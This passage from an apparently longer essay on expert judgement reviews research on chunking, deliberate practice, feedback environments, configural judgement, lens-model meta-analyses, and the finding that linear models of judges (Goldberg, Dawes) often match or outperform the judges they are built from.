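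But the list also disrupted the dermatologists' habit of looking first and deciding for themselves what to notice, because they had to start with someone else's description. They might have recovered their accuracy after a few months of working with lists. Irrelevant features could also have reduced their accuracy, in which case a short list of the important ones would have been safer. Researchers could test these explanations by giving experienced doctors long practice with lists, varying the number of irrelevant features, and comparing reading the list before the photograph with reading it afterwards. Until someone does, the disrupted habit seems to me the more cautious explanation.

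Whichever explanation is right, the experiment is not evidence against scoring rules, because the doctors still combined the features in their heads and nobody tested a formula on the lists. A hospital using a formula could also let its dermatologists examine the patient in their usual way before recording any features.

Novices also use pattern recognition, and it sometimes misleads experts. *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning*, a review of studies mostly from McMaster University in Canada, found that doctors at every level, from novices to subspecialists, diagnose partly by similarity to cases they remember. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that dermatologists still made mistakes on slides that residents found relatively easy. The dermatologists seemed to be confusing the slides with similar past cases, as one would expect if they were relying on recognition rather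 than complex rules.

### Why masters cannot list their chunks

A chess master who has just rebuilt a position can name every piece in it, but can't report which groups of pieces made it recognisable. Gobet and Simon describe work in which masters talked about positions they had seen. The masters mentioned the opening and the main plans, but almost never the clusters of pieces that the timing experiments reveal. They may find these clusters too obvious to notice, or have no words for many of them.

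Chunking therefore explains why experts are fast and why they cannot itemise what they see. They recognise a pattern as a whole, which saves much of the searching but does not give them a list of its parts. A rule that gave each type of piece a fixed number of points would miss such patterns, because a real position and a scrambled one contain the same pieces and would get the same total. Gobet and Simon's program is just as mechanical as that rule, yet it recalls real positions far better than scrambled ones because it has stored tens of thousands of patterns.

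## When experience produces skill

Chess masters need years to store the patterns they recognise. In 1973 Simon and Chase observed that nobody had become a grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense preparation. Many people play chess for far longer than that and never become strong, so time at the board is not enough. Twenty years in a job, which professionals may cite as a reason to trust their judgement, are not enough either. Whether those years made them more accurate depends on how they spent them and what they found out about their mistakes.

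### Deliberate practice and years on the job

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, divided the time people spend on a skill into work, play and *deliberate practice*. Deliberate practice is training designed to correct a specific weakness. The learner gives full attention to a suitable task, gets immediate feedback, and tries again. It is tiring and unpaid, and Ericsson and colleagues claimed people do not enjoy it for its own sake.

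They used baseball to illustrate the difference between playing and practising. A batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, of which one or two might test a particular weakness. With a dedicated pitcher, the same batter could work on that weakness several hundred times in three hours.

Mistakes at work have consequences, so people tend to stick to methods they already trust. Ericsson later wrote that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. The 1993 article describes typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved their performance by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks under a bonus scheme. Some of the gain may have come from working harder, but their years of daily typesetting had not brought them to their limit.

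### Violinists in Berlin and Cleveland

Ericsson and colleagues studied violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin to find out whether deliberate practice separates the best performers from good ones. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers compared them with ten good violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, and kept a diary for a week.

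By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised alone for 7,410 hours on average, the good ones for 5,301 and the future music teachers for 3,420. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among the elite. The diaries showed that students in every group overestimated their current practice by a similar amount, about five hours a week, but nobody could check their memories of childhood practice.

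By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice. In his bestseller *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned this average into a "10,000-hour rule" for becoming an expert. But some of the ten students had practised much less than the average, and all of them were still in training. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that there was no magic number and that Gladwell had counted public performances and paid work as practice. Ericsson thought winning an international piano competition took closer to 25,000 hours. But he had helped to spread the round number himself. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, quote a *Harvard Business Review* article in which he put the minimum for winning international competitions at "10 years (or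 10,000 h)".

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, 13 in each group. The Berlin researchers had told students the purpose of the study, and their interviewers may have known which group each student was in. In Cleveland the interviewers did not know, and the violinists did not know that there were groups. This time the best violinists had practised less by the age of 18 than the good ones (8,224 hours against 9,844), though a difference of that size could easily be chance. As in Berlin, both groups had practised more than the least accomplished violinists, who had practised for 4,558 hours.

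Macnamara and Maitra calculated that practice explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance (how much the violinists differed), compared with 48 per cent in Berlin. The Berlin figure comes from combining the two stronger groups and comparing them with the third. The test statistics in the 1993 article imply a figure of about 38 per cent when all three groups are treated separately, so the drop is smaller than it looks.

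### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They squared the correlation between practice and performance to get the share of variance in performance that practice explained, so a correlation of .5 gives 25 per cent. They revised their figures slightly in a *Corrigendum* (2018). Hambrick and colleagues report the revised shares as 24 per cent for games, 23 for music, 20 for sport, 5 for education and 1 for professions.

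Practice can greatly improve skill and still explain little of the variance between people. In an early experiment by Ericsson and others, a college student trained for more than 200 hours and went from remembering 7 random digits to 79. If every student in a class had trained for exactly 200 hours, hours of practice would have explained none of the differences between them, however much they all improved. The figure for professions therefore does not show that training doctors or pilots is useless. It is also imprecise, because it rests on only seven estimates from 321 people. The 2014 statistics are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.15 to .25, but even at .25 practice would explain only about 6 per cent of the variance.

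The results also depended on how predictable the task was. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Macnamara and colleagues had expected this because earlier research had found that training helps more on predictable tasks.

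Ericsson and Harwell replied that many of the pooled studies had not measured deliberate practice. They defined it as individual training in which a qualified teacher sets a goal the learner can picture and prescribes an exercise that gives immediate feedback, which the learner then attempts repeatedly. They called individual training without such a teacher *purposeful practice*, and merely taking part in an activity *naive practice*. When they kept only studies that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, practice explained 29 per cent of the variance, or 61 per cent after they corrected for unreliable measurement.

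Hambrick and colleagues objected that Ericsson kept changing the definition of deliberate practice. In one commentary he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as support. The strict definition, which requires a teacher to design the practice, is also a problem for the Berlin study, because the researchers asked students how long they had practised alone but apparently not who had designed the exercises. Macnamara and Maitra asked about both and found that teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance in performance than solitary practice did. Hours of any kind of practice can explain only part of the differences in skill. At a Buenos Aires chess club, the players who became masters reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to do so.

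Neither side in this dispute gives professionals much reason to rely on their years of experience. Ericsson and Harwell classify simply doing one's job as naive practice, and few recruiters or admissions officers have a teacher who sets them exercises.

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They found that outstanding young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. The adults had typically improved more gradually and practised a wider range of disciplines. This is further evidence against counting hours in a single discipline. Most professionals don't need to be world-class, but they do need a job in which practice can improve their judgement.

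### Two conditions for learning

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition can develop only when two conditions are met. The first is a *high-validity environment*, a setting in which observable cues have stable relations to what happens next. The validity of the setting limits how good anyone's judgements can become, which is why nobody can learn to predict the toss of a fair coin. The second is an opportunity to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

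A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their better bets win money over time. Kahneman and Klein put share prices and long-term political events at the low-validity extreme. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. One job can contain both kinds of task. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can learn to value a company from its earnings and prospects, but can hardly learn to predict changes in its share price, because the price already reflects what other analysts know.

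People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings with misleading feedback *wicked*, and those with prompt, accurate feedback *kind*.

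People may fail to learn even when they have every chance to. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to develop good judgement, but they often overlooked important information and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are therefore more reliable for ruling out skill than for establishing it.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests, other observations and an interview. He felt strongly that he got to know each candidate, and was sure he could predict how the candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. Learning this did not make him any less sure that he understood the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the *illusion of validity*.

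Kahneman and Klein give no correlation, and the school could presumably report only on candidates it had admitted, which would have made the assessments look somewhat worse than they were. But even if the assessments were slightly better than the results suggested, Kahneman's confidence would still be a poor guide to their accuracy, because it did not change when he learned how poor they seemed.

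People tend to be confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. For example, a candidate who stands straight, speaks firmly and takes charge of a group exercise looks convincingly like a leader, but all three observations may reflect the same self-assurance and be weak evidence of how he would behave in combat. The second and third would then raise an assessor's confidence more than they should. Kahneman and Klein add that skilled and mistaken intuitions come to mind in the same way, so the person having them cannot tell which is which.

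Good feedback can make confidence more informative. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. Forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, and they keep making forecasts for years. Their stated confidence deserves trust because researchers have checked it against the weather. Kahneman's confidence in his judgements of the officer candidates failed the same kind of check.

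### What four jobs teach

The table compares the feedback in four jobs. The parole officer here advises on whether to release prisoners.

| Job | Feedback that arrives | How soon | What never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | The opponent's reply, the result and a computer's analysis | Minutes to hours | Very little, since a computer can assess even the moves not played |
| Anaesthetist | Changes in the patient's blood pressure, breathing and oxygen level | Seconds to minutes | How the patient would have done with another drug and, often, news of problems after discharge |
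| Parole officer | Rearrests and breaches of parole conditions | Months to years | Undetected offences, and what prisoners refused parole would have done |
| Recruiter | Managers' opinions of the people hired, and resignations | Months to years | How rejected applicants would have performed |

Chess players and anaesthetists work in settings with stable cues, and both can learn from small corrections. An anaesthetist who gives slightly too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall, adjusts the dose and sees it recover. Anaesthetists learn much less from experience about which patients will have memory problems three months later, because other doctors are likely to see those patients.

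Parole officers have to predict behaviour that depends partly on things nobody knows at the hearing, such as whether the prisoner will find work. They will probably hear about it if a released prisoner commits a serious crime, but nobody can see the mistake when a prisoner who would have lived peacefully stays in prison. An officer could therefore become more cautious every year without getting better at telling dangerous prisoners from harmless ones.

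Suppose a recruiter hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 16 of them do well. Whether this 80 per cent success rate reflects good judgement depends on how the rejected applicants would have done. If 64 of those 80 would also have done well, their success rate would have been the same, and the firm could have chosen by lottery. If only 24 would have done well, or 30 per cent, the recruiter has skill. The recruiter sees 16 successes among 20 hires in either case, so that record can't show which is true.

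More years of hiring would not solve this problem. Larrick and Feiler explain that to find out whether a cue such as an elite degree predicts success, managers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. Recruiters who wrote down a rating for each applicant could at least check whether the hires they rated highest did best. To learn about the applicants they would normally turn down, they would have to hire some of them anyway or follow their careers elsewhere.

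Recruiters can also make their own predictions come true, as the typhoid doctor did. If a recruiter tells a manager that a new employee is brilliant, the manager may give that employee better projects and more help.

### Shanteau's two lists

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed earlier research to see in which occupations experts performed well, and argued that the nature of the task made much of the difference. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

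Most of the people on the first list judge things, and most on the second try to predict what people will do. Shanteau also found that experts do better when what they are judging stays the same while they examine it, when the task repeats and when feedback is available. A grain inspector has all these advantages over a personnel selector.

The contrast between the lists may partly reflect who did the research. Shanteau noted that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics. Decision researchers often compare experts with the best available formula. Studies of skilled experts more often compare them with novices or peers, which is an easier test. Experts in some occupations on the first list might look less impressive if researchers compared them with a formula.

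Occupations are also too broad a category. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they do well at some tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Success at one task can make people overconfident about another. A psychotherapist may get plenty of feedback on how a patient responds during a session and very little on how the patient is doing years later, but feel equally sure when judging both.

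### Feeling like an expert

Admissions officers are on Shanteau's second list, and they have much the same problem with feedback as recruiters. The officer who senses that a paid coach wrote an essay will usually never find out whether that is right, because a rejected applicant goes elsewhere and an admitted one has no reason to confess. After ten thousand essays, the officer may have learned to recognise coaching, or may only have developed a dislike of polished prose. Either way, the suspicion would come quickly and feel convincing, and the officer might be unable to explain it.

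The neonatal nurses were in a better position to learn, because when they suspected an infection, a blood test could soon show whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein observe that unskilled judges are even less likely than skilled ones to know where their judgements come from. Being unable to explain a judgement is therefore no evidence of tacit knowledge. A record of predictions checked against outcomes would be better evidence.

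## How experts combine many factors

Step 2 of the defence is that experts let the weight of each factor depend on the case. Since about 1960, psychologists have tested this by comparing experts' judgements with the results of a formula whose weights are the same in every case.

### One test score, two weights

Suppose an admissions officer rates applicants from 0 to 100 using two cues, whether the test score was high or low and whether the applicant took a preparation course. Among applicants who took a course, the officer gives 50 to those with a low score and 60 to those with a high one. Among applicants who did not take a course, the officer gives 50 and 80. A high score therefore adds 10 points for applicants who took a course and 30 for those who did not. This is configural judgement, because the weight of the test score depends on another cue.

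A formula that adds weighted cues could favour applicants who had no course, for example by giving each of them 10 extra points, but it couldn't give their test scores more weight than other applicants' scores.

Configural judgement can improve predictions when the reliability of one cue depends on another. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* gives an example in which one cue is right 70 per cent of the time on average and a second cue, taken alone, is worthless. When the second cue has one value, the first is right 90 per cent of the time, and when it has the other value, the first is no better than chance. An additive formula would ignore the second cue, but a person who understood the pattern would use it to decide when to trust the first.

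### Radiologists and stockbrokers

When a radiologist famous for his diagnoses was asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour that had spread, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" Slovic (1968) tells this story in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* to show how mysterious expert judgement can seem. That same year Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer published a study of how radiologists use the signs on an X-ray to judge whether a stomach ulcer is malignant.

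They used analysis of variance, a statistical method that separates the variation in someone's ratings due to each sign on its own from the variation due to *interactions*, where the effect of one sign depends on another. Configural judgement should produce interactions. The radiologists used signs configurally in many instances, but this had only a slight influence on their diagnoses overall. A weighted sum of the signs could predict most of the variation.

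Slovic then applied the method to two young stockbrokers. One of them, Broker A, chose 11 factors he would want to know before recommending a share, such as the dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. Slovic gave each factor two possible values and made up 128 companies from different combinations. The brokers rated each company on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it.

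Individual factors explained 72 per cent of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 80 per cent in Broker B's, while interactions explained only 7 and 5 per cent. Slovic thought these percentages understated configural judgement, because variance depends on the square of an effect. If one factor moves a rating by three points and an interaction moves it by one, the interaction accounts for a quarter of the total movement but only a tenth of the variance. When Slovic measured the effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27 per cent of the total for Broker A and 19 per cent for Broker B. He also suggested counting a factor's whole influence as configural if it took part in any interaction, which raised the configural share of Broker B's variance from 5 to 85 per cent.

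Some of the interactions made sense. Broker A treated a high dividend as a good sign when profit margins were falling and a bad sign when they were rising. He explained that a high dividend makes up for poor prospects in a struggling company, but suggests that a thriving one is investing too little in growth. He gave this explanation only after Slovic had shown him the pattern, so he might have made it up on the spot, as the shoppers did with the stockings. With 55 possible pairs of factors, a few interactions could also look real by chance. But two appeared in almost the same form in both brokers' ratings, so chance is a less likely explanation for those two.

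### Why a weighted sum fits so well

Even strongly configural judgements can look additive. For the admissions officer above, the best-fitting additive formula starts at 45 points, adds 20 for a high test score and adds another 10 if the applicant took no course:

| Applicant | Officer's rating | Formula's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Course, low score | 50 | 45 |
| Course, high score | 60 | 65 |
| No course, low score | 50 | 55 |
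| No course, high score | 80 | 75 |

The formula is never wrong by more than five points. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, it explains 83 per cent of the variance in the officer's ratings, although the officer gives the test score three times as much weight in some files as in others. The formula works because a high score never hurts an applicant. It would do much worse if a high score helped some applicants and hurt others by the same amount.

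A formula can reproduce an expert's verdicts without copying the expert's thinking. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called this kind of model "paramorphic", and the term has since served as a reminder that the model may not describe how the expert reached the verdict.

Researchers may also miss configural judgement by looking for the wrong kind. Much of the early research used data collected by Paul Meehl, in which clinicians judged how disturbed patients were from their scores on the scales of a personality questionnaire. Earlier analysts had failed to find nonlinear judgement in such data. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed Meehl's data with models that included *scatter*, meaning how much a patient's scores differed from one another. Two patients can have the same average score, one because every score is slightly raised and the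 other because a single score is very high. The models that included scatter fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the linear model did.

The good fit of linear models is thus weak evidence against step 2, but much stronger evidence against the claim that no formula could reproduce experts' verdicts. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, notes that clinicians often claim to analyse most or all of the data configurally, yet simple linear models can usually duplicate their conclusions. An office that only wanted to predict its experts' verdicts could often get a good approximation by adding up weighted cues.

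### What experts say they weigh

Experts' own descriptions might reveal configural judgement that a linear model hides, but only if experts know how they use the factors. Slovic asked each broker to divide 100 points among the 11 factors according to how much each factor had influenced him. Broker A's answers were very close to the influence Slovic had calculated from the size of the effects. Broker B's were less accurate. Broker A had also given an elaborate reason for including each of the 11 factors, yet only six had a reliable effect of their own on his ratings.

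A study of magistrates found a wider gap. When a court in England or Wales adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions such as living at a particular address, or to keep the defendant in custody. *On getting inside the judge's mind* (Dhami and Belton, 2017) describes the ideal expressed by the scales of justice, in which a judge considers all the information, weighs each part by its importance and combines the parts into a decision.

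Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, gave 81 magistrates invented cases that varied on nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record, the prosecution's request, and the defendant's age, race and gender. She compared two kinds of model of their decisions, a weighted sum of all nine cues and a short checklist. The checklist predicted conditional bail or custody as soon as it reached a cue with a damaging value, and unconditional bail if it found none. For one magistrate, the only item on the checklist was whether the offence was serious.

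A one-item checklist worked best for three-quarters of the magistrates. On seven new cases, the checklists correctly predicted 66 per cent of decisions on average, compared with 59 per cent for the weighted sum and 63 per cent for a sum with equal weights. Guessing would be right about half the time, so none of the models predicted the decisions well. The comparison also slightly favoured the checklist, because Dhami chose the best number of items for each magistrate but used all nine cues in the sums. She also had too few cases, only 27, to find the best weights by regression.

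Dhami's study of real hearings in two courts gave clearer results. A three-item checklist reproduced about 95 per cent of the decisions she had built it from, and still did well on others. Her later article, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), describes these courts as "passing the buck", because they relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. These earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, which makes it harder to defend relying on the prosecution as a sensible use of somebody else's careful assessment.

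A checklist with several items is configural in a narrow sense, because once one item decides the case, the others have no effect. This is very different from weighing all the items together. The experiment was also unlikely to detect more elaborate configural judgement, because Dhami had designed the cases to measure the effect of each cue separately. She did not consider this a serious limitation, partly because the magistrates she had interviewed beforehand said nothing to suggest that they used cues configurally.

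After the experiment, the magistrates ranked the nine cues by importance. Their rankings hardly matched the order inferred from their decisions, with an average correlation of .09. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since 27 cases are too few to rank the less important cues reliably. Of the 61 magistrates whose decisions fitted a one-item checklist, only 13 ranked that item first, compared with about seven expected by chance.

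The magistrates mostly gave high ranks to the cues they are legally supposed to consider. They gave low ranks to cues such as gender, though gender appeared in the checklists of 17 per cent of them. Some may have had little insight into their decisions, while others may have known what influenced them but reported what should have influenced them. The chairman of one bench, who had heard about the study in advance, wrote to Dhami that he was worried she was "bringing race into it".

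### Splitting accuracy into four parts

The brokers' interactions and the magistrates' checklists don't show whether changing the weights makes an expert more accurate. Researchers can test this with the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952, by comparing judgements with outcomes. The cues are the lens through which the judge has to look at the outcome. In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) credit Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, with pioneering the model's use in studying clinical judgement.

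One well-known lens-model study, by Hillel Einhorn, concerned Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. As Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, summarise it, three pathologists judged the severity of the disease from 193 biopsy slides, using nine cues, and Einhorn compared their judgements with how many months the patients had actually survived. An analyst can fit two weighted sums of the nine cues to data like these, one that best predicts survival and one that best reproduces a pathologist's ratings. The validity of the pathologist's ratings, r, is then

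r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The equation has four terms:

- *Re* is the predictability of the outcome, measured as the correlation between survival and the weighted sum that best predicts it.
- *Rs* is the consistency of the judge, measured as the correlation between the pathologist's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- *G* is the match between the judge's weights and the best weights. It is the correlation between the two weighted sums.
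- *C* is valid insight beyond the linear model. Each sum leaves something unexplained, in survival on one side and in the ratings on the other, and C is the correlation between these two remainders.

Suppose Re is .7, Rs is .8 and G is .9. If C is zero, the pathologist's validity is .9 × .7 × .8, or about .50. If C is .2, the second half of the equation adds .2 × √.51 × √.36, or about .09, which raises validity to about .59. The best weighted sum would have a validity of .70, the value of Re. To match that, the pathologist would need a C of about .46.

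"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rs. The admissions officer in the earlier example always gives the same rating to the same kind of applicant, but has an Rs of only .91, because an additive formula can't reproduce the ratings exactly. A low Rs may therefore come from careless variation or from configural judgement. Careless variation is unrelated to the outcome and adds nothing to C, whereas configural judgement that improves accuracy should make C positive. (In the first half of the equation, a low Rs always reduces validity, which is why some researchers propose replacing the judge with a model of the judge.)

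Step 4 of the defence is that what the rule leaves out makes the expert more accurate. In the lens model, this requires C to be well above zero and large enough to make up for the validity the expert loses through poor weights and inconsistency.

### How large the four parts are

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies covering 49 tasks. They left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, because professionals often get little feedback at work. They also calculated averages corrected for measurement error and other shortcomings of the studies.

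| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (r) | .55 | .39 | .45 |
| Match of weights (G) | .81 | .63 | .77 |
| Consistency (Rs) | .80 | .77 | .85 |
| Predictability (Re) | .79 | .73 | .81 |
| Insight beyond the linear model (C) | .05 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Karelaia and Hogarth's review found higher validity than Kaufmann and colleagues' review largely because it included learning experiments. In tasks that gave judges no chance to learn, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average validity of .44, much closer to the other review's .39. Kaufmann and colleagues left C out of their analysis because earlier work had put its average at only .08.

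The averages for C are weaker evidence about professionals than they appear. Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as zero for the many laboratory experiments that did not report it. This was reasonable, because the experimenters had usually generated the outcomes so that there was nothing to find beyond the linear model. But the average of .05 therefore includes many tasks in which no judge, however skilled, could have shown insight beyond that model.

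Average C was .17 for experts and .03 for novices. This is some of the best evidence for the defence in the lens-model research, though the effect of C on accuracy is small. With the experts' averages (G = .68, Rs = .83 and Re = .74), the first half of the equation comes to about .42 and the second half to about .06. This calculation is rough, because averages from different tasks may not combine neatly.

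The experts were no more accurate than the novices overall. Their weights matched the best weights less closely, with a G of .68 against .83, but they tended to face less predictable tasks. When Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in Re and C, experts matched the best weights about as well as novices and were more consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found similar uncorrected validity for experts (.37) and students (.40). Uncorrected validity varied widely between fields, from .50 in business to .40 in medicine and .22 in psychology.

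### Cues that nobody listed

Defenders of expert judgement can reasonably object that many of these studies gave experts little chance to show whether they notice things no form records, because researchers chose in advance what information the experts would see. Slovic's brokers saw 11 factors, each with only two values, and Dhami's magistrates read descriptions built from nine cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth's results support the objection. In some tasks, researchers gave judges the value of each cue. In others, judges had to work out the values themselves, and often identify the cues too, as a pathologist does when looking at a slide. Average C was .13 when judges had to find the cues and .03 when they received them. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who found the cues were also more accurate, with an average validity of .62 against .46. The tasks and judges differed, so something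 else may account for part of the gap, but Karelaia and Hogarth attributed the higher C to judges using information that the researchers had left out of their models.

An expert can raise C in two different ways, by using cues configurally or by using an unlisted cue. Suppose a pathologist notices an odd texture on some slides, always treats it as a bad sign, and is right to do so. If the texture is not among the nine listed cues, the pathologist's C will be above zero even though the pathologist gives every cue a fixed weight. The hospital could then ask pathologists to rate the texture from 1 to 5 and add it to the formula as a tenth cue. This remedy would fail only for decisive facts that are too rare for anyone to put on the form.

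If adding texture to the formula eliminated the pathologist's advantage, the advantage would have come from seeing something the form didn't record. If some of the advantage remained, the pathologist might be combining the cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot, or using another cue that nobody had listed.

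## Why simple fixed weights work so well

A hospital that adds texture to its form as a tenth cue still has to decide how many points the texture is worth. The choice of weights usually affects a rule's accuracy much less than the choice of cues does, although people who dislike scoring rules often complain that any choice of weights is arbitrary.

### Building a scoring rule

To build a scoring rule, an admissions office first chooses the cues and turns each into a number. A higher number should always predict success, so the office would have to reverse a cue such as the number of failed courses. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, advises leaving out any cue if nobody knows whether a higher value predicts success or failure.

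The office then puts the cues on one scale, usually by *standardising* each cue, which means subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the applicants are spread. One of Dawes's two applicants to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. If test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 70, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant is 1.4 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, a total of 0.4. The second is 0.4 above on the test and 1 above on grades, a total of 1.4, and ranks higher.

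The rule that added the test score to one hundred times the grade average ranked them the other way round. Under that rule, a standard deviation was worth 70 points on the test but only 20 in grades, so the test counted three and a half times as much as grades, whether or not anyone intended it.

With standardised cues z₁, z₂ and so on, the rule is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where each w is a weight. The office can get the weights from a regression on past students' results, if it has enough of them. Dawes put the requirement at 15 or 20 cases for each cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. It can also borrow weights from published studies, ask its staff how much each cue should count, or give every cue the same weight.

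### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

An office with no record of outcomes could still fit a model of the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a model could predict better than the judge it came from. He reanalysed ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. Each psychologist had used 11-scale personality-test profiles to rate 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, from least to most psychotic. The criterion was each patient's actual diagnosis, either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the two groups differed in complex patterns across the scales, so a weighted sum of the scales should have done badly.

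Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. When he checked these models against the diagnoses, 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. The average gain was small, from .28 to .31. The largest gain was .07, and no psychologist beat their own model by more than .01.

| Source of the prediction | Validity |
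|---|---|
| Best-fitting weighted sum of the 11 scales | .46 |
| Goldberg's formula using five scales | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | .43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |

Goldberg also built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, all new patients, and 72 per cent were still more accurate than the psychologist they modelled, by an average of .02.

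The average of the 29 psychologists' ratings did better than a model of a typical psychologist, and slightly better than a model of that average. One psychologist's lapses tend to cancel out another's, so averaging had already removed most of the error that a model removes. But averaging takes much more work, since all 29 have to read every file.

### Why an imperfect copy can be better

Goldberg's models kept only each psychologist's average weights, so they left out the effects of boredom, fatigue and the previous file. They also left out any insight that a weighted sum cannot express.

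The lens equation gives the size of both effects. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no insight beyond the weighted sum, so its validity is simply G·Re. For the pathologist with Re = .7, Rs = .8 and G = .9, the model reaches .9 × .7 = .63. The pathologist reaches .50 if C is zero. To draw level, the pathologist needs enough insight beyond the linear model to close the gap:

C × √(1 − .7²) × √(1 − .8²) = .63 − .50

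This gives a C of about .29, well above the experts' average of .17 in Karelaia and Hogarth's review. By the same calculation, Goldberg's psychologists needed a C of only about .13, because their task was less predictable, but they averaged .08. In one of the seven settings they clearly beat their models, by .20 to .13, with a C of .19. They had apparently noticed something in those 181 profiles that a weighted sum missed.

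Other studies have also favoured the judges. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, models of 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant were .05 less valid than the doctors, and models of agency managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed were .08 less valid than the managers.

Whether experts or models are more accurate can depend on how the analyst prepares the cues. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, which Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms, and models of their judgements were right about 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than the officers they modelled. The ratio of assets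 to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly, better than both the officers and the models.

### Weights chosen at random

In 1971, Dawes argued that models of judges work because they extract the valid principles that a judge follows inconsistently. The following year he told audiences, "I was wrong." In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes explains that he had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered at all, and asked a research assistant to try random ones. The assistant first made sure that every cue counted in the right direction. A computer then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974.

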